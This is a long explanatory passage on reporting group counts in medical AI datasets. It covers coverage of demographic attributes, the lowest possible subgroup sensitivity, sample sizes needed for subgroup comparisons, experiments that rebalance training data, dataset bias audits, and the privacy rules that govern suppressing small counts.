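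The formula for effective sample size applies here too, with hospitals in place of patients. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that when a characteristic is strongly tied to the medical practice, the effective sample size approaches the number of practices. A hospital may use the same type of scanner for all its patients, so 1,000 patients from five hospitals can amount to five observations of scanner type.

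Lotfinia and colleagues had data on race for two of their X-ray collections, each from one American hospital. All 552 Hispanic test patients and 1,567 of the 2,082 Black patients came from MIMIC-CXR, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from the other hospital. With the hospitals combined, 40 of 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC, but none did within either hospital alone. This may be partly because each hospital has fewer patients, which makes real differences harder to detect, so the result does not prove that the models ranked all groups equally well. The change in results after separating the hospitals does show why a paper should give the count for each group at each hospital.

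A model may also learn to recognise the hospital an image came from. Vangala and colleagues predicted whether a brain scan showed a tumour from properties of the file, such as its size and dimensions, without using the image. They reached a balanced accuracy of 95.9% because the dataset combines sources with different proportions of tumours. The networks they tested were not given these file properties, but the images themselves may contain similar traces of their source. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites evidence that current models for tissue slides still detect where a slide came from.

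### Labellers

Labellers are another group to count. In SCIN, ten dermatologists provided the diagnoses. Three reviewed each of the first 750 submissions that came with self-reported information, and one reviewed each of the rest. Readers can therefore measure agreement between dermatologists for at most 15% of the 5,033 cases. Agreement may have been lower on cases without self-reported information, since the dermatologists knew less about them.

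Hugging Face's *SCIN Dataset*, a copy of the released data, has separate columns for whether each dermatologist judged the images good enough for diagnosis and for assessing skin type. Two more columns record the same judgement for the skin tone raters in the United States and India. A photograph can be good enough for rating skin tone but not for diagnosis, so coverage can differ between labels.

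The American raters assigned a Monk scale tone of 6 or darker to 3.8% of cases, and the Indian raters to 8.0%. The Indian raters also used the lightest tone more often (10.4% against 4.1%), so they did not simply rate everyone as darker. Each case had one rating from each country, so the habits of individual raters could explain some of the gap. To judge that, a reader needs to know how many raters each country had and how many cases each one rated.

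Contributors' own answers on the Fitzpatrick scale differ even more from the dermatologists' estimates:

| Fitzpatrick type in SCIN | Self-reported | Estimated by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| I (always burns) | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| II | 24.9% | 40.2% |
| III | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| IV | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| V | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| VI (never burns) | 6.6% | 0.6% |

Only 2,500 contributors reported a skin type, while the dermatologists could also assess photographs from people who had not. The columns therefore describe different sets of people, which could explain some of the difference but not all of it. About 164 people reported type VI (6.57% of 2,500). Even if the dermatologists had assigned a type to all 5,033 cases, they would have chosen type VI for only about 29, so at least 135 of the 164 must have received a different type or none.

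Self-reported skin type is better for describing who took part, because people know from experience how their skin reacts to the sun and a photograph does not show it. A developer testing whether a model works on skin that looks dark in a picture may prefer an estimate from the photograph. Ward and colleagues note that self-assessment has known limitations and that lighting affects estimates from photographs. If a paper fills gaps in the self-reports with estimates, readers cannot tell whether a change in the proportion of dark skin came from the people or from the method.

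Estimated labels can also be incomplete. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024), in *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, found skin types in only three of 54 public datasets. These included PAD-UFES-20, where the skin type was known for 1,494 of 2,299 images (65.0%), and Fitzpatrick17k, where it was known for 16,012 of 16,577 (96.6%). When Ward and colleagues compared PAD-UFES-20 and other datasets with SCIN, they assumed that the labelled images in PAD-UFES-20 represented the third that had no label.

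### Texts and synthetic records

For some datasets, nobody outside the original project can count the patients. One example is IU X-ray, a public collection of X-ray reports from Indiana that Fan and colleagues used to test their model. Their table of patient characteristics lists 3,955 reports and 7,470 images but gives the number of patients as "not reported". No breakdown by age, sex or race is public either.

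A paper can still describe such a collection usefully. If each report is about one patient, the 3,955 reports set an upper limit on the number of patients. The paper can state that coverage is 0% for age, sex and race, name the network of hospitals, and warn that users cannot split the data by patient. It should also identify the version, because published counts differ. Fan and colleagues tested their model on 4,168 records from a preprocessed file, while Johnson and colleagues describe the collection as having 3,996 reports and 8,121 images. Using the whole collection only for testing, as Fan and colleagues did, avoids having the same patient in both its training and test sets.

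A dataset can remove people's names and still let readers count them. Johnson and colleagues replaced names in the MIMIC-CXR reports with underscores but kept a random number for each patient. They also removed the radiologists' names and signatures, but the published files have no substitute number for each radiologist. Many chest X-ray labels come from radiologists' reports, and radiologists phrase things differently, so the number of radiologists matters for the same reason as the number of dermatologists in SCIN. A hospital could publish that total without identifying anyone.

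For other texts, it may be unclear whom to count. A therapy transcript includes a therapist and a client, and Anglin notes that one therapist's utterances are likely to resemble each other. A dataset of transcripts should report the number of therapists and the number of clients. On a health forum, one person may have several accounts, and a parent may post about a child. The curator can count posts, accounts and websites and say that the number of people is unknown, but calling the accounts "patients" would be a guess.

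Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real ones, add no new patients to a dataset. Suppose a hospital trains such a program on 2,000 patients and generates 100,000 records. If ten of the real patients had a rare disease, about 500 of the synthetic ones might have it too, but they would be variations on ten people. The useful denominator is the 2,000 source patients, along with the coverage of each attribute among them. The curator should also state whether the program's settings changed the proportions of any group, since a dataset that is 50% female may have been generated from one that was 20% female. Developers also need to know which patients the program was trained on, so that they do not test a model on the same people whose records were used to generate its training data.

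## What group counts say about accuracy in each group

A model's overall accuracy is an average over everyone in the test data, so good results for most people can hide bad results for a few. If a paper reports a group's size but no results for it, readers can still calculate how badly the model could have done for that group.

### The lowest accuracy a group can have

Suppose 100 people with a lung disease have a chest X-ray, and a model detects the disease in 84 of them. The model's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it identifies, is 84%. If 47 of the 100 are women, the worst case for women is that all 16 people the model misses are women. It would then detect the disease in 31 of the 47 women (66%) and in every man.

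To get a general formula, write *x* for the group's share of the people with the disease. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

overall sensitivity = *x* × group's sensitivity + (1 − *x*) × everyone else's sensitivity

The group's sensitivity is lowest when everyone else's is as high as possible, which is 1. Substituting 1 and rearranging gives:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / *x*

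If the model missed at least as many people as the group contains, it could have missed everyone in the group. The formula then gives zero or a negative number, and a negative number counts as zero.

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of commercial radiology AI and found that few reported results by subgroup. It uses this formula to show what readers of the other studies cannot rule out. Its 84% is the average of 64 sensitivity figures from 27 studies of Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program that reads chest X-rays, and its 47% is the average share of women. The 66% is therefore an illustration, and readers need a study's own figures to calculate the limit for that study.

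The formula gives much lower values for smaller groups. The table uses the typical share of each racial or ethnic group in the reviewed studies.

| Group | Typical share of patients | Lowest possible if overall sensitivity is 85% | If 90% | If 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64.8% | 77% | 85% | 92% |
| Asian | 14.0% | 0% | 29% | 64% |
| Black | 9.8% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 6.8% | 0% | 0% | 26% |

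If a group makes up 14% of patients, its sensitivity could be zero whenever overall sensitivity is 86% or lower. Walston and colleagues give the threshold as 85%, one of the values in their table.

Sensitivity is measured only in people with the disease, so the lowest sensitivity a model could have in a group depends on its overall sensitivity and the group's share of those people. The group's share of the whole cohort can be very different, and using it instead gives the wrong minimum. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. People under 60 supplied 44% of the images but only about 31% of the images with an effusion, because 16% of their images showed one, compared with 28% for older people. If a model had an overall sensitivity of 84% on these images, its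 lowest possible sensitivity for people under 60 would be 48%. Using their share of all the images would put that minimum at 64%.

For *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom the model correctly clears, *x* is the group's share of people without the disease. For plain accuracy, *x* is the group's share of everyone. The formula does not work for AUC, which compares cases with non-cases, because a case and the non-case it is compared with may come from different groups.

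Missing values also affect *x*. In the invented dataset used earlier, 40 of 100 patients gave their ethnicity and 10 of them were Black. Suppose all 100 have a disease and a model finds 90 of them. If *x* is the share among known, 25%, the lowest possible sensitivity for Black patients is 60%. But those 10 may be the only Black patients in the dataset, and the model could have missed all of them. A guaranteed minimum has to use the share of all, 10%, which gives a sensitivity of zero.

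The worst case is extreme because it requires the model to make all its mistakes on one group. Readers who think the model finds at most 95% of cases in any group can make the assumption milder by using 0.95 instead of 1 as the sensitivity for everyone else. The minimum for women in the first example then rises from 66% to 72%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it rises only from zero to 16%, so the overall result still gives almost no information about that group.

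### How many patients a group needs

A group's lowest possible sensitivity depends on its share of the data, so it is the same for 14% of 100 people as for 14% of 100,000. The number of people matters when researchers measure the model's accuracy for the group directly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports both group sizes and results for a model that detects an enlarged heart on X-rays. On one measure, the 95% confidence interval was plus or minus 2 percentage points for 12,635 images of White patients and plus or minus 6 points for 1,164 images of Black patients. The White group has about 11 times as many images, and its interval is about a third as wide, because precision improves with the square root of the number of records.

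Walston and colleagues estimated how many patients a study needs to compare a tuberculosis detector's sensitivity in men and women. They call their method the Wilson confidence interval equation. A Wilson interval contains every true sensitivity *p* that is compatible with the result, meaning that the observed proportion lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The formula in their supplement, however, is the usual one for comparing two proportions:

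*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of people with tuberculosis needed in each group, *p* is the target sensitivity, 90%, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities to tell apart, 95% and 85%. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, the chance that the study detects the difference if it exists. The result is *n* = 139.94. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, the study needs 139.94 ÷ 0.10, or about 1,399 patients of each sex.

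About 140 people with tuberculosis are enough to measure a model's sensitivity in one group to within about five percentage points. If the model finds 126 of 140 cases (90%), the 95% Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 93.9%. However, a study with 140 cases of each sex can reliably detect only a gap of ten points or more between men and women. Detecting a five-point gap, such as 92.5% versus 87.5%, would take about 563 people with tuberculosis of each sex, or roughly 5,600 patients of each sex if one in ten has the disease.

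Walston and colleagues applied the ten-point version to 21 tuberculosis datasets and found that 14 were probably too small. Fourteen also fall short if each study's own reported sensitivity replaces the 90%, although one of them is a different dataset. The total number of patients is a poor guide to which datasets pass. One with 929 patients, about half of whom had tuberculosis, has enough women (282, when it needs 270), while another with 2,190 patients has too few (1,046, when it needs 1,139) because only 12.3% of its patients had the disease.

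Dividing by the overall prevalence assumes that men and women in the study are equally likely to have tuberculosis. If 14% of the men and 6% of the women had it, the study would need about 1,000 men and 2,330 women. Authors can remove the need for this assumption by reporting how many people in each group had the disease. The formula also assumes one independent record per person, so studies with repeated images should use the effective sample size instead of the image count.

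A dataset that is too small alone can still be useful if researchers can pool it with others. Six of the 14 small datasets come from one publication and together include about 700 people with tuberculosis. If the same program read all the X-rays, that is enough to look for a ten-point gap between the percentages of men and women with tuberculosis that the program found, even if only a third of those people are women. Pooling requires published counts from each dataset of how many men and women had tuberculosis and how many of each the program found.

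### Training data with more or fewer women

The counts discussed so far describe test data. Readers also use the composition of the training data to guess whether a model works for a group, and several teams have tested that guess by changing the composition and retraining the model.

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients in a US National Institutes of Health collection. They trained neural networks to recognise 14 conditions on datasets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of images from women. Each dataset had 48,568 images, and men and women had the same number of cases of each condition. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections, and got consistent results with three network designs and a second collection,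 CheXpert.

Networks trained only on men did worse on women, and vice versa. When one sex supplied only 25% of the training images, average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. With a balanced set, the networks did about as well on each sex as when that sex supplied all of the training images.

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (2021), Groh, Harris and colleagues trained a network on Fitzpatrick17k images to choose among 114 skin conditions. In three runs, they trained it on only two of the six Fitzpatrick skin types and tested it on the other four. In another run, they trained it on a random 80% of all images, with or without skin-type labels, and tested it on the rest. Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time.

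| Skin types in training data | Training images | Accuracy on type I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | 7,755 | – | – | 15.9% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| III and IV | 6,089 | 10.0% | 13.0% | – | – | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| V and VI | 2,168 | 4.4% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 12.9% | – | – |
| All types (random 80%) | 12,751 | 15.8% | 16.9% | 22.2% | 24.1% | 28.9% | 15.5% |

In the first three rows, the network did best on skin types close to those in its training set. Its accuracy on type V was 21.1% after training on types III and IV, but 10.1% after training on types I and II, even though the training set for types I and II was larger. Accuracy in the third row is low partly because that training set had only 2,168 images.

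In the last row, which is closer to how developers usually train a model, the number of images did not predict accuracy. The collection has roughly 4,800 images of type II skin and 1,500 of type V, but the network was right for 16.9% of type II images and 28.9% of type V images. Groh and colleagues found no systematic pattern by skin type. Differences in the mix of conditions between skin types may explain some of this. For example, 25 of the 114 conditions have no images of type VI skin.

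### When balancing the data makes little difference

Alloula and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment for many attributes. They first trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then continued the training on 11 further sets of equal size, in which one group supplied 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. They did this nine times and fitted a straight line to the group's balanced accuracy (here the average of sensitivity and specificity) against its share. The table gives the estimated gain as the share goes from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups.

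| Attribute | Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | Skin lesions (HAM10000) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Age | 0.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Race (White or not) | −0.3 points | – |
| Front or side view | 3.4 points | – |
| Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 points | – |
| Source of the images | – | 12.9 points |
| Random groups, as a check | 0.0 points | −1.0 points |

The share of women hardly mattered for the chest X-ray model, and the type of scanner mattered more. This seems to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues, but the studies used different designs. Alloula's model had already trained on X-rays of both sexes before the shares changed, while Larrazabal's networks had previously trained only on everyday photographs. Alloula's model was also trained to detect one condition instead of 14. Developers increasingly start from a model that somebody else has trained on a large mixed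 collection. The make-up of that collection, which they may not know, may then matter more than the make-up of their own dataset.

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share matters when the model represents the group differently inside its network. A network turns each image into a list of numbers before making its prediction. The *total variation distance* measures how far the distributions of these numbers differ between two groups, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the distance between the groups is at most ε among patients with the same diagnosis, they prove that for two models trained on different mixes:

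change in group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by 0.2 points, changing the mix can raise or lower the group's accuracy by at most 10.2 points. The proof assumes that training does not change how the network represents images. The team measured the distance one number at a time and averaged the results, which can understate the true distance. The limits they calculated are therefore estimates. In all three real datasets, the measured distances correlated with how much a group's share mattered, including when the team trained models from scratch.

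They also tested two large chest X-ray models that other teams had trained on more than a million images each. Balancing the further training data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by scanner type or view raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points. A paper that lists only age, sex and ethnicity may therefore omit the attributes that affect its model most.

Other studies found gaps that balancing did not close. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, varied the share of women in training data from two widely used chest X-ray collections. Balancing often reduced the gap between men and women more than other methods did, but part of the gap remained. They also tested whether breast tissue makes the task harder in women by leaving the lungs underexposed on the X-ray. They concluded that the main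 cause was factors specific to each dataset, not anatomy. The anatomical explanation had seemed reasonable because, as *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes, the shadow of the breast also makes these X-rays harder for radiologists to read.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that performance closely followed the make-up of the training data. The youngest and oldest patients, who were under-represented, did have worse results, but the results by sex are less clear. The model did better on men in all three datasets that recorded sex, and the gap was largest in CheXpert, where women supplied about 40% of the images. The other two datasets had a more even split, but in one of them, the collection Larrazabal and colleagues used, women supplied 43.5%. A difference of three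 or four points is unlikely to explain the larger gap in CheXpert. Models can also do better on women, as *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* found with brain scans.

More data can help most groups and leave the gap between the best and worst unchanged. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes a model that trained on synthetic X-rays before real ones. On MIMIC-CXR, performance improved for seven of eight groups defined by sex and race, but the AUC gap between the best and worst groups stayed at 0.149. The gap in missed diagnoses fell from 0.260 to 0.210, although the confidence intervals overlap.

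Some accuracy gaps between men and women have causes that counting them would not reveal. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is often treated with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models did worse on people who had a pneumothorax but no drain, and on people who had a drain but no pneumothorax. The models were apparently using the drain as a sign of the disease. Patients without a drain often still need a diagnosis. If women in a dataset were less likely than men to have a drain, such a model would miss more of their cases, even if the dataset had equal numbers of women and men.

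Counts are therefore a poor substitute for results by subgroup. If a group has few or no people in the training data, there is good reason to suspect that the model is less accurate for that group, particularly if it was not first trained on a mixed collection. An even split is only weak evidence that the model works well for every group. Extra training on a balanced dataset also failed to improve Cao's kidney injury model for women at VA hospitals. The counts in the test data are more informative, because they determine how low a group's accuracy could be for a given overall accuracy, and how precisely it can be measured. Readers need those counts even when a paper reports results by subgroup, since 90% accuracy on 10 patients is much weaker evidence than 90% on 1,000.

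### Auditing a dataset for hidden bias

Researchers can also use recorded attributes to check whether a model could exploit them. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method developed at Johns Hopkins University with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its journal publication in July 2026. An earlier version for medical images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), introduced the two quantities that G-AUDIT measures.

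The first measure is *utility*, or how much knowing an attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, adjusted for chance. The second is *detectability*, or how well a program can work out the attribute from the image or text itself. To measure detectability, the researchers divide the data into parts, train a model to predict the attribute on all but one part, and test it on the part left out, repeating this until every record has a prediction. A model can only take a shortcut through an attribute that it can detect and that helps to predict the label, so attributes that score high on both measures are the most suspicious.

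The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic's photographs often included a ruler for measuring tumours, so a model could learn the shortcut of associating rulers with cancer, then fail on a smartphone photograph without one.

Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, for a model that separates malignant from benign lesions.

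| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions are the most suspicious, probably because they indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. The researchers had first resized every image to the same dimensions, so traces of the source must remain in the pictures. To estimate the possible harm, they added an artificial marker to images, trained models while varying how often the marker agreed with the diagnosis, and tested them on images where it always indicated the wrong diagnosis. For markers with about the same utility as the year or image size, AUC fell by about 0.2. That is close to a worst case, because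 the marker was perfectly detectable and always misleading in the test images.

The result for skin colour needs more caution, because the researchers excluded every image with any missing attribute. In 2021, Groh and colleagues listed ISIC 2019 among the datasets with no skin type labels. The archive may have added some labels since, but if only a small part of the 25,331 images had one, the whole audit describes only those images. An audit should therefore report how many images it used, just as a paper should report the denominator of a percentage.

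The method was also applied to 5,201 passages from Johns Hopkins medical notes that might contain stigmatising language about patients. For two of three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Race and sex may still matter. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the children's clinic patients were Black, so a model that relies on specialty could treat these groups differently. In a third dataset, of 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as the absence of a temperature reading. A model can learn from whether a value is missing, for example if one hospital orders fewer tests than another.

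G-AUDIT ranks attributes that a model might use as shortcuts, but it does not measure the model's accuracy for any group. Someone with medical knowledge still has to decide whether an attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate clue, as age often is. Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* describes another tool, AEquity, which its developers used to find and reduce bias in a chest X-ray dataset.

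An audit of this kind, like ordinary subgroup results, can only cover attributes that somebody recorded. The study of synthetic X-rays reported no subgroup results for VinDr-CXR because sex, age or both were missing for more than 83% of the test patients. *Slice discovery* partly avoids this limit. A program groups images that a model represents similarly, then checks the model's accuracy in each group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* used it after a comparison by recorded attributes had found only slight differences. A person then has to work out what the images in a low-accuracy group have in common, which is much easier with recorded attributes. The evidence about chest drains, for instance, came from images labelled for whether a drain was present.

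## Small groups, privacy and counts that cannot be published

A curator may know how many people in a dataset belong to a group but have good reason not to publish the number. If a table shows one Black woman in her sixties with a genital infection, anyone who knows she took part can learn her diagnosis. This is the most serious objection to publishing every count, because the people most at risk belong to the small groups that the counts are meant to make visible.

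### How a combination of attributes identifies someone

Suppose a clinic removes the names and addresses from six records and publishes the rest.

| Record | Age | Sex | Ethnicity | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–39 | Female | White | Eczema |
| 2 | 30–39 | Female | White | Acne |
| 3 | 30–39 | Male | Black | Psoriasis |
| 4 | 30–39 | Male | White | Eczema |
| 5 | 60–69 | Female | Black | Genital herpes |
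| 6 | 60–69 | Male | White | Psoriasis |

Each age band, each sex and each ethnicity appears in at least two records, but only records 1 and 2 match on all three. A neighbour who knows that a woman in her sixties is in the data can find her diagnosis in record 5. Attributes like these are called *quasi-identifiers*. OpenSAFELY is a secure platform where researchers analyse English health records. Its guidance, *Applying statistical disclosure control*, warns that nobody can list quasi-identifiers in advance, because the same attribute may identify people in one setting and not in another.

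A few attributes can be enough to identify someone, even in a large population. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on synthetic data, cites Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex single out 87% of Americans, and an estimate by Rocher and colleagues that 15 attributes single out 99.98%. In the United States, hospitals can share records under the Safe Harbor method after removing a fixed list of identifiers, but *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) notes that some quasi-identifiers may remain. A bigger dataset does not necessarily protect people either. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) gives the example of brain scans from people with tumours. Few people have a brain tumour, so an attacker starts with a short list of candidates.

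In March 2026 *The Guardian* tested whether a volunteer could be identified from the data of UK Biobank, which holds health data from 500,000 volunteers. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, researchers had accidentally put participants' data online dozens of times, and one file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. A reporter found one volunteer's diagnoses using only the month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants that there was no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified". This is compatible with the test, because the volunteer had agreed to it. A month later, overseas commercial platforms were reported to be listing UK Biobank data. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*,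 use these reports to argue that oversight must continue after researchers get access.

### Recovering a hidden count

The UK Biobank files had a separate entry for each person. A table of totals is much safer but can still let readers identify people. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) explains the rule for data from Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Researchers may not publish any count from 1 to 10, or any figures that would let someone calculate one. The policy's example is a table of 2,690 patients who had the same procedure.

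| Age | True count | One count hidden | Two counts hidden | Bands merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 70–74 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 75–79 | 290 | 290 | 290 | 290 |
| 80–84 | 94 | 94 | hidden | 100 (aged 80 or over) |
| 85 or over | 6 | hidden | hidden | |
| Total | 2,690 | 2,690 | 2,690 | 2,690 |

Hiding only the 6 doesn't protect it, because readers can calculate it as 2,690 − (1,900 + 400 + 290 + 94). If the 94 is hidden too, which statisticians call *secondary suppression*, readers can work out only that the two oldest groups have 100 people between them. Merging the two bands gives the same information more neatly.

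Two harmless-looking tables can also reveal a person when a reader subtracts one from the other. In an example from OpenSAFELY, one table counts 20 people aged 21 to 30, 8 of them with heart disease. Another counts 19 men in that age band, 7 of them with heart disease. The data therefore include one woman of that age, and she has heart disease. Successive versions of a dataset carry the same risk if only a few contributors join or leave between them.

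Percentages can also reveal small counts. If a paper reports 200 White patients with diabetes and says that 4% of them have stage III cancer, a reader can work out that there are 8, which breaks the CMS rule. Leaving out the denominator is a poor remedy, because it can mislead readers about coverage and still expose the small group. NHS Digital's *Disclosure control methodology for Hospital Episode Statistics* points out that a precise percentage often has only one possible numerator and denominator unless the denominator is fairly large. If a clinic has fewer than 46 patients, for instance, 30.43% can only mean 7 of 23.

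### Minimum counts, rounding and noise

Most large data holders set a minimum size for published counts. All of Us, a US government research programme that aims to enrol at least a million people, sets one of the strictest minimums.

| Data | Counts that researchers must hide | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare and Medicaid (ResDAC) | 1 to 10 | Exact |
| All of Us | 1 to 19 | Exact |
| English health records (OpenSAFELY) | 7 or fewer, though usually not zero | Rounded to the nearest 5 |
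| English hospital statistics below national level (NHS Digital) | 1 to 7 | Rounded to the nearest 5 |

The All of Us *Data and Statistics Dissemination Policy* bans counts of "1 to 20" in one place and counts below 20 in another, so it is slightly unclear whether a count of exactly 20 is allowed. Duke's *Cell Size Suppression Requirements* applies to counts of 1 to 9 in the university's own patient records. These thresholds are conventions, and no number is safe in every setting. Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health used to suppress any result linked to fewer than five people, but its *Managing data disclosure risks in public reports and dashboards* replaced that rule with case-by-case assessment.

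Rounding makes subtraction much less useful to an attacker, and NHS Digital adopted it partly because a computer can apply it without anyone checking each table for a second cell to hide. The threshold and the rounding have to be chosen together. OpenSAFELY used to hide counts of 5 or fewer and round the rest to the nearest 5, so a published 5 had to be a 6 or a 7. It raised the threshold to 7 to fix this.

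Rounding can badly distort small percentages. NHS Digital's method turns 8 of 27 (30%) into 10 of 25 (40%). Its analysts therefore publish a percentage only if the rounded denominator is at least 400, which keeps the error within one point. The public figures for All of Us can overstate small groups. According to SC CTSI, a research institute in Southern California, the programme displays any count below 20 as 20 and rounds larger ones up to the next multiple of 20. A group of 3 among 1,245 people would appear as 20 among 1,260, or 1.6% instead of 0.2%.

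Curators can also add small random changes, called *noise*. NHSBSA's *Statistical Disclosure Control* (2020), from the body that processes prescriptions in England, describes *Barnardisation*, which randomly adds 1 to some cells and subtracts 1 from others. *Differential privacy* is stricter. It adds enough noise to make the published figures almost equally likely whether or not any one person is in the data. A change of three people hardly affects a count of 5,000 but can turn a count of 5 into 2 or 8.

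Hiding a very small count usually does little harm when readers are judging a single dataset. A developer who reads "fewer than 11 of 2,690" still knows that the group is under 0.4% of the patients and far too small for measuring accuracy. Hiding counts does more harm when readers want to pool datasets. If 20 hospitals each have 8 Native American patients with tuberculosis and each hides the number, nobody outside can tell that there are 160 in total, enough to measure a model's sensitivity in that group to within about five percentage points. A central body could add up the counts before the hospitals hide them.

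The rules can also make it harder to report a model's accuracy. Suppose a model detects a disease in 37 of 40 women who have it. Read literally, the CMS rule forbids publishing the sensitivity of 92.5%, because a reader can calculate from it that the model missed 3 women. Authors could report a rounded sensitivity with a confidence interval, or ask the data holder for an exception, which All of Us allows in rare cases.

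Most rules for suppressing small counts allow zeros to be published, but *Data quality and disclosure control for hospital-based tooth extraction data*, a British government page, hides them because a hospital's records may miss extractions that a community dentist carried out at the hospital. Similarly, a zero in an ethnicity table should mean that staff asked about ethnicity and nobody belonged to the group.

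### Masked values in SCIN

SCIN has a separate entry for each contribution, so Ward and colleagues had to protect combinations of attributes as well as totals. They reported ages in ten-year bands and masked or merged any combination that fewer than 10 people shared.

A minimum cell size of 10 lowers coverage most for the rarest groups. Suppose 1,000 contributors all give their age and ethnicity. Group A has 970 people and group B has 30, and both are spread evenly over five age bands. Each band then has 194 people from group A and 6 from group B. Every group B count is below 10, so if the curator masks ethnicity in those records, all 30 people lose it. Overall coverage of ethnicity is still 97%, but it is 100% for group A and 0% for group B.

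The curator could widen the age bands for group B instead, with one band for people under 50 (18 people) and another for everyone else (12 people). The dataset would then keep the ethnicity of all 30 people and lose only some detail about their age. This is better for developers comparing ethnic groups but worse for those studying a disease that changes with age.

Counting people before masking the records also helps, because the curator can then publish that group B has 30 members even if no record shows who belongs to it. Alderman and colleagues recommend giving attributes only in aggregate when they could identify or endanger someone, for example in countries that imprison or execute people for their sexual orientation. In the invented dataset, publishing the total would still reveal the masked people's ethnicity, because all 30 people of unknown ethnicity must belong to group B. Masked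 people would be much harder to pick out in SCIN, because about 2,400 contributors have no recorded ethnicity.

Ward and colleagues do not report how many values they masked, or whether the coverage figures in their supplement come from before or after masking, so readers can't tell how many missing ethnicity values were masked for privacy and how many were left unanswered. STANDING Together asks curators to explain unknown values where they can, and three separate counts would provide most of that explanation. The following invented example has two hospitals, one of which never asks about ethnicity.

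| Ethnicity in the released records | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Recorded | 550 |
| Not asked | 300 |
| Not answered | 120 |
| Masked | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 |

Coverage is 55%, but 580 of the 700 people who were asked answered (83%). The first hospital could close most of the gap by changing its form. The 120 people who did not answer are a harder problem, because their reluctance may depend on their ethnicity. The curator knows the answers of the 30 masked people and can include them in the group totals, which narrows the range for any group's true share from 45 points to 42.

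These counts belong in the summary table. In individual records, "unknown" is safer than "masked", which would mark someone as belonging to a rare group. The CMS rule covers patients whom a study excluded, so a summary row with 7 masked people would break it. The curator would have to merge that row with another.

### Legal limits on collecting ethnicity

Ethnicity is sometimes missing from a dataset because the law restricts its collection. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) classes both health data and data revealing racial or ethnic origin as special category data. It prohibits processing them unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent, or scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. National rules also differ. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity and discrimination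 may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race, so a French dataset may have country of birth where a British one has ethnicity.

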